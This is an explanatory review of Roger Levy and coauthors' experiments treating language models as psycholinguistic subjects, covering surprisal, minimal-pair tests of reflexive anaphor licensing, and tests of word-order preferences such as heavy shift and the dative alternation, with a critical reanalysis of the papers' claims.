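# Roger Levy and coauthors on reflexive anaphors and word order preferences in language models

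## Treating a language model as a subject in a psycholinguistic experiment

Given the opening of a sentence, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Engineers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts better, so whatever it represents about English grammar was learned from that text and not from rules someone wrote in. What it learns matters to engineers, who want software that orders its words the way readers find natural, and to linguists, who have argued for decades about how much grammar a learner could get from examples alone.

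Roger Levy is a cognitive scientist who joined MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2016, according to MIT's *Roger Levy* page, and chairs the MIT faculty from 2025 to 2027. In *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?* (2019), Futrell and Levy asked whether models favor the same word orders as people do when English allows more than one. RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, were the leading language models of the day. Earlier studies had concluded that models had not learned which noun a word like "herself" can refer to, and Hu, Chen and Levy took up the same question in *A Closer Look at the Performance of Neural Language Models* (2020).

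In the lecture slides *The Acquisition and Processing of Grammatical Structure*, Levy (2022) describes the method the two papers share: "run controlled experiments on models as if they were subjects". He asks a technical question, what generalizations the models are learning, and a theoretical one, how far a flexible learner with no strong built-in bias toward hierarchical structure could get from good examples alone, without corrections. In his view, we can learn something from the models about what is learnable, and they are a powerful tool for estimating what a reader should expect next, but they are not a theory of how people represent or process language.

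### What an average score hides

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by its perplexity on text it was not trained on, with lower perplexity being better. For a text of N words, perplexity is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power −1/N. A model with a perplexity of 57 predicts, on average, about as well as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely words at each step.

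Perplexity is averaged over all tokens (roughly, words), so a model could get every reflexive wrong and its perplexity would hardly change. Hu, Chen and Levy count about 31,000 uses of "themselves", "himself" and "herself" combined in the 90 million tokens of one model's training text, or about one token in 2,900.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models with better perplexity also do better on grammar. They trained several kinds of model on the same newswire text, using four dataset sizes from 1 million to 42 million tokens, and ran each model through 34 sets of grammatical tests. At every size, an ordinary recurrent network had lower (better) perplexity than a "recurrent neural network grammar", which learns from parse trees as well as words. On the largest dataset, their perplexities were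 57 and 70. Yet the network grammars as a class did better on the grammatical tests.

In an interview for Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), Levy said that researchers who work with collections of natural text soon find that the constructions that matter to a theory are rare and come with confounds they don't understand. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, avoid these problems by writing their own sentences, changing one feature and keeping the rest the same.

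The simplest such design is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Usually one is grammatical and the other is not. In his lecture *What can language models tell us about language?* (2026), Levy's coauthor Richard Futrell gives the example of "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, gives the grammatical sentence about 3.25 times the probability of the other.

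Comparing the probabilities of strings that don't form a minimal pair can be badly misleading. In the same lecture, GPT-2 gives the scrambled string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, and the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times smaller. The two strings use different words and describe different things, so we can learn very little about grammar by comparing their probabilities. A minimal pair removes most of these differences.

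### Surprisal

Probabilities of whole sentences are tiny and awkward to handle, so researchers convert them to surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. For a sentence of words x₁ to xₙ:

S(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ p(x₁…xₙ) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each given the words before it, as the right-hand side of the formula shows.

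Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns "Dogs" a probability of 1/1,024 as the first word, "chase" 1/64 after "Dogs", and "cats" 1/4 after "Dogs chase". The surprisals are 10, 6 and 2 bits, so "Dogs chase cats" has a total surprisal of 18 bits. If "chases" replaces "chase" and has a probability of 1/1,024, while the other two values stay the same, the total for the ungrammatical sentence is 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 bits. The 4-bit gap means that the model assigns the grammatical sentence 2⁴, or 16, times the probability of the ungrammatical one. GPT-2's ratio of 3.25 for the rusty keys is a gap of about 1.7 bits.

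This measure lets researchers run experiments designed for people on models with little change. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", readers first take "brought" as the main verb. They stumble at "tripped", where they have to reinterpret the sentence as being about a woman to whom somebody brought a sandwich. Readers have less trouble if "brought" is replaced with "given", which cannot be a main verb here, or if "who was" is added before it. For *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) wrote 29 sets of sentences like this, each with all four combinations of the two changes, and treated a model's surprisal at the main verb ("tripped" in this example) as the counterpart of a person's reading time.

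Both English models they tested showed the human pattern. Surprisal at "tripped" was highest when neither aid was present, and higher than the aids' separate effects would predict. The design also exposed a flaw that, like the human pattern, a perplexity score would not show. Even after "given", the models assigned "tripped" a lower probability than when "who was" came first, as if "given" were only a noisy hint about the structure.

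Futrell and Levy give three reasons for using surprisal. One is that training a language model means lowering its average surprisal on the training text, so surprisal is directly related to what the model learned to do.

Another is that surprisal predicts how hard a word is for people to process. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace this idea to the linguist John Hale and to Levy. Hale tied reading times to the probabilities assigned by a parsing program in 2001, and Levy developed the idea in 2008 by treating processing difficulty as a problem of allocating resources. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Levy found that reading time rises almost linearly with surprisal, across six orders of magnitude in probability. According to Levy's slides, a tenfold drop in probability adds around 10 milliseconds.

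This second reason is contested. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three models of similar size with people's guesses about how a sentence would end. The best correlation was 0.45, agreement was poorer for improbable words, and the models built up their predictions across their internal layers in quite different ways. They object to the habit of treating different models' surprisals as interchangeable. Levy concedes a related point in his slides: when a sentence violates a grammatical expectation, the models' numbers do not quantitatively match human behavior. These problems seem to affect the two papers only to a limited extent, because neither involves predicting reading times and their central comparisons are between sentences within the same model.

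The remaining reason is that surprisal measures preference between sentences, even when both are good English. A higher value means that the model assigns a sentence a lower probability than the alternative.

### A rule and a preference

That last property matters because the two papers test different kinds of knowledge. In "John knew that Paul disappointed himself", the word "himself" can refer to Paul but not John. Linguists call such a word a reflexive anaphor. A noun phrase licenses a reflexive when it has the right position and features, such as number and gender, for the reflexive to refer back to it. Licensing is categorical, meaning that the sentence is ungrammatical if no noun phrase licenses the reflexive.

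English allows both "give a book to Tom" and "give Tom a book", and speakers prefer one or the other, slightly or overwhelmingly, depending on factors such as the length of the phrases. Futrell and Levy call these soft preferences and tested them in four syntactic alternations, which are choices between two grammatical constructions with nearly the same meaning.

To test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, the experimenter checks whether it gives the ungrammatical version of a sentence a lower probability than its grammatical counterparts. The model passes or fails each item. When the test is of a preference, both word orders are acceptable, so the experimenter lengthens a phrase or replaces a noun for a person with a noun for an object, and checks whether the difference between the two orders' scores, in bits, changes. Preferences also have no established correct answers to compare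 the model's results with, so Futrell and Levy asked native speakers to rate the sentences from 1 to 5.

The distinction between hard constraints and soft preferences is clearer within a language than across languages. Futrell and Levy point out that the features behind soft preferences in English often act as hard constraints in other languages. A model that has learned such a preference in English has therefore learned a distinction that determines what is grammatical in some other language.

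Researchers testing whether a model has learned a rule must also decide how hard the test should be. Hu, Chen and Levy distinguish two aims. An engineer who wants a model to behave like a person should demand good results even on rare constructions and with crude tests. A scientist who wants to know what can be learned from text alone should give the model "a fair shot" at showing what it has learned. They chose the second aim, which seems right for their question. However, while success under carefully balanced conditions shows that the model has learned something relevant, it is weaker evidence of how dependably the model uses that knowledge to predict everyday text.

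### The models

The two models that appear in both papers are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and summarizes it in a fixed-length list of numbers. It updates the list at each word and uses it to compute the probabilities for the next word. Because the list never grows, the LSTM has to discard some information about earlier words.

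- **JRNN** comes from a 2016 paper by Rafal Jozefowicz and others at Google. It has two layers of 8,196 units each, and its training text was the One Billion Word Benchmark, about 800 million tokens by the count in Levy's slides.
- **GRNN** comes from a 2018 paper by Kristina Gulordava and others. It is much smaller, with two layers of 650 units, and it learned from 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia.

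The comparison between these amounts and a child's experience is a little unsettled. Futrell and Levy warned in 2019 that both models were trained on many more words than a typical child encounters, but Levy's 2022 slides put the amount of language in a childhood near the size of GRNN's training text.

Both papers also include a baseline, a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four words before it using counts of short word sequences. Futrell and Levy fitted theirs to the One Billion Word Benchmark; Hu, Chen and Levy used GRNN's Wikipedia text. The baseline controls for the possibility that a result requires no grammar, only a memory for which words tend to occur side by side. In "The keys to the old cabinets are", the four words before the verb are "to the old cabinets", so a 5-gram model can't use "keys" to choose "are". If an LSTM succeeds where the baseline fails, the baseline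 alone can't show which of Futrell and Levy's two explanations applies: the LSTM has learned something stated over more abstract features than particular words, or something that spans a longer distance.

Hu, Chen and Levy added models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A Transformer draws directly on the other words in the text instead of on a running summary of them.

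### A line of experiments

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg used this approach before Levy did, in a 2016 test of whether LSTMs make verbs agree with their subjects. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues extended it to a range of constructions in 2018, testing JRNN and GRNN on several of them. They reported that the models kept track of where they were in a sentence's structure, but that none of them learned the conditions that license reflexives. A revised study, *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), concentrated on how the models track sentence structure, where they had done better. Futrell and Levy's paper on word order, which appeared in January 2019, tested soft preferences rather than hard rules. A year later, Hu, Chen and Levy re-examined the failure on reflexives with better-controlled sentences. In the spring of 2020, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues gathered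 this kind of test into 34 suites, the basis of the public SyntaxGym website, and ran them on 20 combinations of model type and training size.

JRNN and GRNN are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, describe minimal pairs as the most common way to evaluate the syntax of large language models, and most of the models they review are Transformers. Researchers have also adapted the design for languages other than English. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) compares three noun forms instead of two, one right and two wrong, because it tests three cases. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) extends the design to sign language. Levy still uses minimal pairs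 too. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), he, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues developed a theory of when such comparisons reveal grammatical knowledge and tested it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

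## Testing a rule: which noun a reflexive can refer to

### Locality and c-command

In "The fathers said the women near the boys saw themselves", three plural noun phrases match "themselves" in number, but English speakers take it to refer only to the women. Linguists explain this with two conditions that a noun phrase must meet for a reflexive to refer to it.

Locality requires a reflexive to be in the same clause as the noun phrase it refers to. "The fathers" is the subject of "said", outside the clause that contains "themselves", so it does not meet this requirement.

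C-command concerns positions in a syntax tree, a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Two phrases are siblings if they sit directly under the same larger phrase. A phrase c-commands its siblings and everything inside them, and a phrase with no sibling c-commands whatever the phrase above it c-commands. "The women near the boys" and "saw themselves" are siblings that make up the inner clause, so the first c-commands "themselves". "The boys" is in the same clause as "themselves" and is the closest noun to it, but its only sibling is "near", so it does not c-command "themselves".

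A model has to learn the two conditions together, from words that are hard to predict. Hu, Chen and Levy point out that nothing earlier in a sentence ever requires a reflexive. A subject creates an expectation of a verb that agrees with it, but "the women saw" can continue with "themselves", "the boys", "a film" or many other phrases. Words like "himself" are also used as intensifiers, as in "The president himself signed my book", where the two conditions don't apply, so many uses of "himself" in the training text give a model no evidence about them.

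### The earlier failures

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, gave models the opening of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a singular and a plural reflexive as the next word. After "The bankers who the pilot embarrassed hurt", the correct choice is "themselves", because "the pilot" is inside a relative clause. The correct choice is "himself" after "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed", where the pilot's clause is a sentential complement, meaning that it is the object of a verb such as "thought". Hu, Chen and Levy reproduce figures for GRNN, which preferred the correct reflexive in 55% of the relative-clause items and 86% of the sentential-complement items. Guessing would give 50%.

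Futrell and colleagues tested gender instead of number. They compared "himself" with "herself" after nouns for occupations that people associate with men or women. They put a second such noun between the subject and the reflexive, where it could not be the antecedent. If JRNN had learned the rule, only the subject's gender would have affected its surprisal at the reflexive. One comparison fit the rule. When the intervening noun didn't match the reflexive, surprisal was lower if the subject did. But they judged that the model had failed overall.

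### Two flaws in the tests

Both studies kept the opening of the sentence the same and compared different reflexives, but these reflexives are not equally common. GRNN's training text contains about 17,000 uses of "himself", 10,000 of "themselves" and 4,000 of "herself". A word's overall frequency is one of the easiest things for a model to learn. On frequency alone, "himself" is about 4.25 times as probable as "herself", an advantage of about 2.1 bits (log₂ 4.25).

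Suppose GRNN has learned that a female subject favors "herself", and that such a subject multiplies the odds of "herself" over "himself" by four, or 2 bits. If "himself" starts with an advantage of slightly more than 2 bits, it remains slightly more probable and the experimenter records an error. When "himself" is correct, the same advantage produces a success whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject. If each reflexive is correct half the time, a large enough advantage pulls accuracy toward 50%, so a score near chance could come from a model that has learned the rule or from one that hasn't.

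The head start varies with the pronouns compared and the training text. Marvin and Linzen compared singular with plural pronouns, for which the head starts in GRNN's training text are smaller, about 0.8 bits for "himself" over "themselves" and 1.3 bits for "themselves" over "herself". In JRNN's training text, "himself" appears 124,000 times and "herself" 34,000 times, which gives "himself" a head start of 1.9 bits.

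The other flaw was the choice of nouns. Both studies used occupations that were almost all stereotypically male, such as "banker" and "senator". "The banker hurt herself" is grammatical, so a model that assigns it a low probability has learned a stereotype rather than made a grammatical error. Many of these nouns are also rare, and models with small vocabularies don't include them.

### The new design

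Hu, Chen and Levy turned the comparison around. They kept the reflexive the same and varied the words before it, so the reflexive's overall frequency is equal on every side of the comparison. Each sentence has one noun phrase that is in a position to license the reflexive and one that is not. An item comes in three conditions:

| Condition | Example | What matches "herself" in number |
|---|---|---|
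| Baseline | The mother near the girl saw herself | Both nouns |
| Distractor | The mother near the girls saw herself | Only the licensing noun |
| Ungrammatical | The mothers near the girl saw herself | Only the other noun |

Levy and coauthors varied number rather than gender because English marks number more often and because models had already learned to make verbs agree with their subjects in number.

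For their new materials they chose ten common nouns whose gender is part of their meaning, such as "mother", "girl" and "man", and balanced the five female nouns against the five male ones for frequency. Each noun appears equally often in both positions, so the item above also has the variant "The girl near the mother saw herself". Each noun appears equally often with each of 15 verbs. This counterbalancing keeps a chance association between a noun and a reflexive from favoring one condition. Each new test had 60 items per reflexive.

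A model gets an item right only if the reflexive is less probable in the ungrammatical condition than in both of the others. If the order were random, each condition would be equally likely to have the lowest probability, so chance is one third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surprisal of "herself" is 9 bits in the baseline, 12 in the distractor condition and 11 in the ungrammatical one. Comparing only the baseline and ungrammatical conditions would count this as a success, but the three-way rule counts it as an error because changing the irrelevant noun raised the surprisal more than changing the relevant one.

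Hu, Chen and Levy used three constructions to separate the two conditions on licensing:

- **Relative clause:** in "The mother that the girls liked saw herself", "the girls" fails both locality and c-command.
- **Sentential complement:** in "The mothers said that the girl saw herself", "the mothers" c-commands the reflexive but is not local.
- **Prepositional phrase:** in "The mother near the girls saw herself", "the girls" is local but does not c-command the reflexive. The earlier studies had concentrated on the other two constructions and had not isolated c-command.

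They also ran the first two constructions with nouns and verbs from Marvin and Linzen's study, adapted to the new design.

### Results

They tested four models besides JRNN, GRNN and the 5-gram baseline. Transformer-XL and BERT are Transformers. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, though here only the final full stop came after the reflexive. RNNG is a recurrent neural network grammar, and TinyLSTM is an ordinary LSTM with the same vocabulary. Both learned from the same 950,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed text, but only RNNG received the parse trees.

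The scores below are proportions of items correct, averaged over "himself", "herself" and "themselves". Chance is 0.33. "Old" marks Marvin and Linzen's nouns, which the two small models lack.

| Construction | BERT | Transformer-XL | JRNN | GRNN | RNNG | TinyLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause, old | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Relative clause, new | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
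| Sentential complement, old | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Sentential complement, new | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Prepositional phrase, new | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The 5-gram model scored 0.33 on every test. A model that assigns the reflexive the same probability in all three conditions would also be expected to score 0.33, because Hu, Chen and Levy count a tie as correct one time in three.

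The four larger models were close to perfect on sentential complements and clearly less reliable on relative clauses. Hu, Chen and Levy suggest that distance may be responsible, because in a relative clause the licensing noun is farther from the reflexive than the distractor is. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the licensing noun is also farther away in the prepositional-phrase items, where BERT scored 0.99 and GRNN did much better than on relative clauses with the same set of nouns. A relative clause also puts an extra verb between the licensing noun and the reflexive.

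RNNG scored higher than TinyLSTM on all three constructions, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap on all except prepositional phrases, where the scores were 0.62 and 0.43. On relative clauses, both models scored below chance. Parse trees seem to have helped with c-command, but the two models also differ in architecture, so the trees may not account for the whole difference. The training text contains "herself" only 12 times, so both models had very little to learn from.

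### "Himself" and "herself"

The averages combine results that differed between pronouns. For sentential complements with the old nouns, a distractor that mismatched the reflexive in number raised surprisal significantly more at "herself" than at "himself" or "themselves". With the new nouns, this difference remained only in RNNG and TinyLSTM.

Hu, Chen and Levy hypothesize that a distractor such as "senators" still partly matches "himself", through the male stereotype, but matches "herself" in neither gender nor number. This explanation is incomplete. Changing "senator" to "senators" removes only the match in number, and does so for both pronouns, so the two features would have to combine in some way other than simple addition. The effect disappears in the larger models, which is better evidence that the old nouns caused it. For the small models, the rarity of "herself" is a plausible cause.

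### How much stronger is the evidence?

Hu, Chen and Levy conclude that the models "consistently show stronger evidence of learning" than earlier work had reported. Comparing raw accuracies isn't enough to check this, because chance is 0.50 on the old test and 0.33 on the new one. A rough correction is to compute (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. GRNN's 0.55 on the old relative-clause test becomes (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10.

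Of the neural models, only GRNN and BERT have scores on both tests. BERT's earlier scores come from a 2019 report by Yoav Goldberg.

| Rescaled score | Old test | New design, old nouns | New design, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNN, relative clause | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| GRNN, sentential complement | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BERT, relative clause | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| BERT, sentential complement | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

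The claim holds for GRNN on sentential complements with either set of nouns. On relative clauses, GRNN improved greatly with the old nouns, but most of that gain disappeared with the new ones, which were supposed to be the fairer test. BERT hardly changed. The word "consistently" is therefore too strong for relative clauses.

Changing the nouns also had opposite effects on the two LSTMs. GRNN's raw accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.45, while JRNN's rose from 0.41 to 0.68, and both changes are well outside the confidence intervals. A single relative-clause score for either model depends heavily on which words the experimenter chose.

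### Two shortcuts

A model could pass some of these tests without using sentence structure, just by predicting that a reflexive will match the nearest noun before it. In "The mother said that the girls saw herself", the nearest noun is "girls", so the model would correctly give this ungrammatical sentence the lowest probability of the three. It would get every sentential complement right this way. In the other two constructions, the nearest noun is the distractor, so the model would give the distractor sentence the lowest probability and score zero.

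A model that matches the reflexive to the first noun in the sentence would get every item with a relative clause or prepositional phrase right and every item with a sentential complement wrong. Using both nouns wouldn't help if the model weighted them by order alone, because the noun with more weight would determine the result on each item.

High accuracy on one construction is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, and the near-perfect scores on sentential complements are the least informative in the table. TinyLSTM's scores of 0.82 on sentential complements and 0.16 on relative clauses suggest that it relies on the nearest noun. Neither shortcut can explain why the larger models beat chance on all three constructions, although GRNN does so only narrowly on the new relative clauses.

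The three tests together still don't rule out every shortcut. A model could pass them all by matching the reflexive to the first noun unless it has seen "said that". Hu, Chen and Levy use locality and c-command to organize their experiments, but do not claim that the models learn these properties as such. The models may have learned something about the data that has little to do with structure.

### Later studies of reflexives

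In *Can language models capture syntactic associations without surface cues?*, Lee and Schuster (2022) tested GPT-2 under the same three conditions. In "The artist promised the lawyers to make fun of himself", the reflexive refers to the subject of "promised". If the verb is "persuaded", it refers to the object. The smaller of their two GPT-2 models scored 100% on verbs like "persuade" and 4% on verbs like "promise", where chance is 33%. The larger model, with about 13 times as many parameters, reached only 23% on the "promise" type. When "promise" had no object, as in "The lawyer promised to make fun of himself", both models scored 100%.

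This is close to what the nearest-noun shortcut predicts. The models had little chance to learn otherwise from text, since Lee and Schuster found only one relevant example with "promise" in a corpus of more than a billion words. Some English speakers also reject "promise" with an object, but GPT-2's surprisals didn't fit that pattern either.

Other languages allow a reflexive to refer outside its clause. In the Mandarin equivalent of "Jack knew Mary trusted self", the word *ziji* ("self") can mean Mary or Jack. If "I" replaces "Mary", *ziji* can only mean the speaker. Yang (2025), in *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, compared 21 models with native speakers on this and several other constraints. People chose the nearer antecedent in 17.5% of the ambiguous sentences and in 92.5% of those with "I". A small Chinese GPT-2 chose it in 82.5% and 100%, so its high score on the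 sentences with "I" came mostly from a general preference for the nearer antecedent. Many BERT-type models preferred the farther one.

On sentences constructed for the study, the best model averaged 71.5%, compared with 95.5% for people. GPT-4o matched people on sentences from a corpus, scoring 99%, but scored only 68.5% on the constructed ones. Yang suspects that the corpus sentences were in GPT-4o's training data.

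Turkish reflexives can also refer outside their clause. In *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?*, Karakaş (2026) gave two models 100 sentences like "Ali saw that Fatma watched self". Trendyol-LLM, a model adapted to Turkish, favored the nearer antecedent 71 times, and OpenAI's o1-mini did so 48 times, no different from chance. However, Karakaş inferred each model's reading from whether it preferred "Fatma watched" or "Ali watched" as a continuation. Fatma does the watching whoever "self" is, so a preference for "Fatma watched" may have nothing to do with the reflexive.

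To learn where models get this knowledge, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on text with and without the sentences that contain reflexives. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs from BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of English minimal pairs. With up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text, accuracy was 75.0% for the model trained on the full text and 49.9% for the one trained on the filtered text, where chance is 50%. The smallest model scored slightly higher with the filtered text (61.7%) than with the full text (58.1%).

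The drop in the largest model shows that it needed those sentences, but not that it learned the structural rule from them. Filtering removed the reflexives, and a model that has never seen "herself" can't have learned which nouns the word should match. BLiMP also compares different reflexives after the same opening, a practice that Hu, Chen and Levy criticized. In this study, the software that divides text into tokens split "himself" in two and left the other reflexives whole, which put "himself" at a disadvantage. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted for length, the full model's score fell to 62.1%.

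Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used BLiMP to study the internal units of seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they found the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Anaphor agreement concerns whether a reflexive matches its antecedent in features such as number. Its units overlapped by 15% with those for other kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, and by 6% with those for unrelated phenomena. BLiMP also tests binding, which concerns where the antecedent can be. The units for these tests overlapped hardly more with one another (6.5%) than with those for other phenomena (5.2%). The evidence is mostly correlational, but it suggests that models match a noun's features somewhat separately from finding the right noun, and Hu, Chen and Levy's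 items require both.

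## Testing a preference: which word order a model favors

### Four choices and three factors

Unlike the licensing of reflexives, choices between word orders are mostly a matter of degree. Futrell and Levy studied four of them:

- **Heavy noun-phrase shift:** "The publisher announced a book on Thursday" or "The publisher announced on Thursday a book".
- **Particle shift:** "Kim gave up the habit" or "Kim gave the habit up".
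- **Dative alternation:** "The man gave the woman the book" or "The man gave the book to the woman". The woman is the recipient and the book is the theme.
- **Genitive alternation:** "the woman's house" or "the house of the woman". The woman is the possessor.

"Announced on Thursday a book" sounds wrong to most speakers. It sounds much better if "a book" becomes "a new book from a famous author who always produced bestsellers". Linguists call such a long phrase heavy, and they call moving it after "on Thursday" heavy noun phrase shift.

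The same three factors influence all four choices. Short phrases tend to come before long ones, definite phrases ("the woman") before indefinite ones ("a woman"), and phrases for people and animals before phrases for things. Linguists call the last factor animacy.

These preferences are more abstract than the preference for "I ate apples" over "I apples ate", which a model can learn by counting short strings of words. The rule "short phrases come first" doesn't mention any particular words, so to apply it to a new sentence, a model needs some record of where a phrase starts and ends. To apply a preference based on animacy, it must treat "woman" and "dog" as alike and "book" as different. Futrell and Levy reason that a model which shows these preferences on well-controlled sentences must, on some level, have learned the abstractions needed to state them. They also had a practical interest,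 since earlier work had found that text-generation programs do better with such preferences built in, and building them in would be unnecessary if language models learn them anyway.

### Measuring a preference in bits

Futrell and Levy preregistered each experiment by filing a public plan in advance. They adapted 40 heavy-shift items from a 1998 study of speakers and wrote 32 items for particle shift and 16 each for the dative and genitive alternations.

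A heavy-shift item has four versions, with a short or long noun phrase in either order. The tests of reflexives compared surprisal at one word, but reordering a sentence changes the probabilities of many words, so Futrell and Levy used the total surprisal of the sentence. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Noun phrase | "announced [a book] on Thursday" | "announced on Thursday [a book]" | Preference for the first order |
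|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 bits | 47 bits | 7 bits |
| Long | 85 bits | 88 bits | 3 bits |

The preference is the surprisal of the reversed order minus the surprisal of the standard order. With the short phrase, the model gives the standard order 128 (2⁷) times the probability of the reversed order. With the long phrase, the ratio is only 8 (2³).

The long sentences have much higher surprisal because they contain more words. This would ruin a direct comparison of long and short sentences, but the extra words appear in both orders, so most of their cost disappears in the subtraction. What remains is the interaction:

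Interaction = preference with a short phrase − preference with a long phrase

In this example, the difference is 7 − 3 = 4 bits. The model still favors the standard order when the phrase is long, but less strongly, which is the length effect Futrell and Levy were looking for. The formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign and would give −4 here, but the text treats a positive value as evidence for the effect.

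The same subtraction helps with datives, where one order has an extra "to". That word lowers the sentence's probability whether the phrases are short or long, so its effect also largely cancels out.

To test whether an interaction was larger than expected by chance, they used a statistical model that let items differ in overall surprisal and in the size of the effect. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

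### The human ratings

Futrell and Levy recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to rate the sentences from 1 to 5. They kept data from 55, excluding anyone who was not a native English speaker or who got more than a fifth of the simple comprehension questions wrong. For particle shift, they used ratings from an earlier unpublished study, keeping 156 of its 196 participants by the same criteria.

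Earlier researchers had based the sentences in their rating experiments on natural text, so they had not varied length, animacy and definiteness directly. Futrell and Levy believed their experiment was the first to do so. They analyzed the ratings in the same way as the surprisals, using rating points instead of bits. They report that none of the models showed the heavy-shift effect as strongly as people did. This difference is hard to interpret because bits and rating points have no common unit, so it is safer to compare the direction of the effects.

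### Length

Length had the clearest effect. The table gives the interactions for the two alternations where Futrell and Levy report them in bits.

| Alternation | JRNN | GRNN | 5-gram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy shift | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Particle shift | 16.9 | 7.8 | 4.1 |

In heavy shift, a long noun phrase cut JRNN's odds in favor of the standard order by a factor of 16 and GRNN's by a factor of 4. Even with long phrases, neither the models nor the raters preferred the reversed order on average.

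Particle shift had much larger effects, including one in the 5-gram model, which can't represent the length of a phrase. Its four-word window is a likely explanation. In "Kim gave the habit up", "gave" is among the four words before "up", so the model can use it to predict "up". In "Kim gave the habit that was preventing success in the workplace up", the four words before "up" are "success in the workplace". The 5-gram model therefore penalizes the long version because the verb is outside its window. The effects in both LSTMs were significantly larger, so a four-word window can't fully explain them.

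In the dative alternation, a long recipient favored "gave the book to the woman" and a long theme favored "gave the woman the book". A long possessor favored "the house of the woman". These effects were significant in all three models and in the human ratings. In datives, the effects were significantly weaker in the baseline than in JRNN.

### Animacy

Futrell and Levy varied animacy in only two of the alternations. In the genitive alternation, an animate possessor favored the word order of "the woman's house", as it did in the human ratings. The effect was significant in JRNN (p = 0.03) and GRNN (p < 0.001), but not in the baseline (p = 0.09). The animacy of the thing possessed had no significant effect on models or people.

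Earlier research on particle shift had found that an animate object favors the order with the particle last. None of the models showed a significant effect of animacy. Human raters showed the expected effect with short objects, but the effect reversed with long ones, which surprised Futrell and Levy. Because the human pattern is unclear, the models' failure to show the effect is hard to interpret.

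The animacy tests are also less well controlled than the length tests. Each item was either animate or inanimate, so the tests compare sentences with different words, and the effects of the words themselves don't cancel out. In the genitive test, 16 items had to cover four combinations of possessor and thing possessed.

### Definiteness

In datives, both LSTMs were more inclined to put the recipient first when it was "the woman" than when it was "a woman" (p < 0.001 for JRNN and p = 0.01 for GRNN), but the baseline was not. The theme's definiteness also had a small effect on JRNN, in the direction linguists would expect. Neither the recipient's definiteness nor the theme's had a significant effect on the human ratings. In genitives, definiteness had no significant effect on the models or the raters.

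A larger study suggests that people do have this preference, and that Futrell and Levy had too little human data to detect it. Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, collected 50,136 judgments from 1,011 people on 5,000 pairs of datives with 200 verbs. People moved a slider toward the order they preferred. A definite recipient shifted responses by 3.9 points toward "gave the woman the book", and an indefinite theme shifted them by 2.2. Both effects were significant, but small compared with the 16.3 points for a short recipient.

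Hawkins and colleagues also tested JRNN and GRNN, and again found effects of definiteness in both but not in a 5-gram model. The two LSTMs therefore seem to have learned a real preference that an experiment with 55 raters and 16 items was too small to detect.

### Did the LSTMs beat the baseline?

Futrell and Levy state in their abstract that the RNNs' performance "is not matched by an n-gram baseline model". This is largely true of JRNN, whose effects were significantly larger than the baseline's in heavy shift, particle shift, dative length and possessor animacy.

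GRNN beat the baseline significantly in particle shift and on the definiteness of recipients, but not on the animacy of possessors or in heavy shift. In heavy shift, GRNN's effect of 2.0 bits was significant and the baseline's 1.2 bits was not, but the difference of 0.8 bits between them could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that GRNN learned more about heavy shift than the baseline did. The abstract's claim about RNNs in general is too broad, and so is its statement that they learn definiteness, because the evidence for that comes only from datives.

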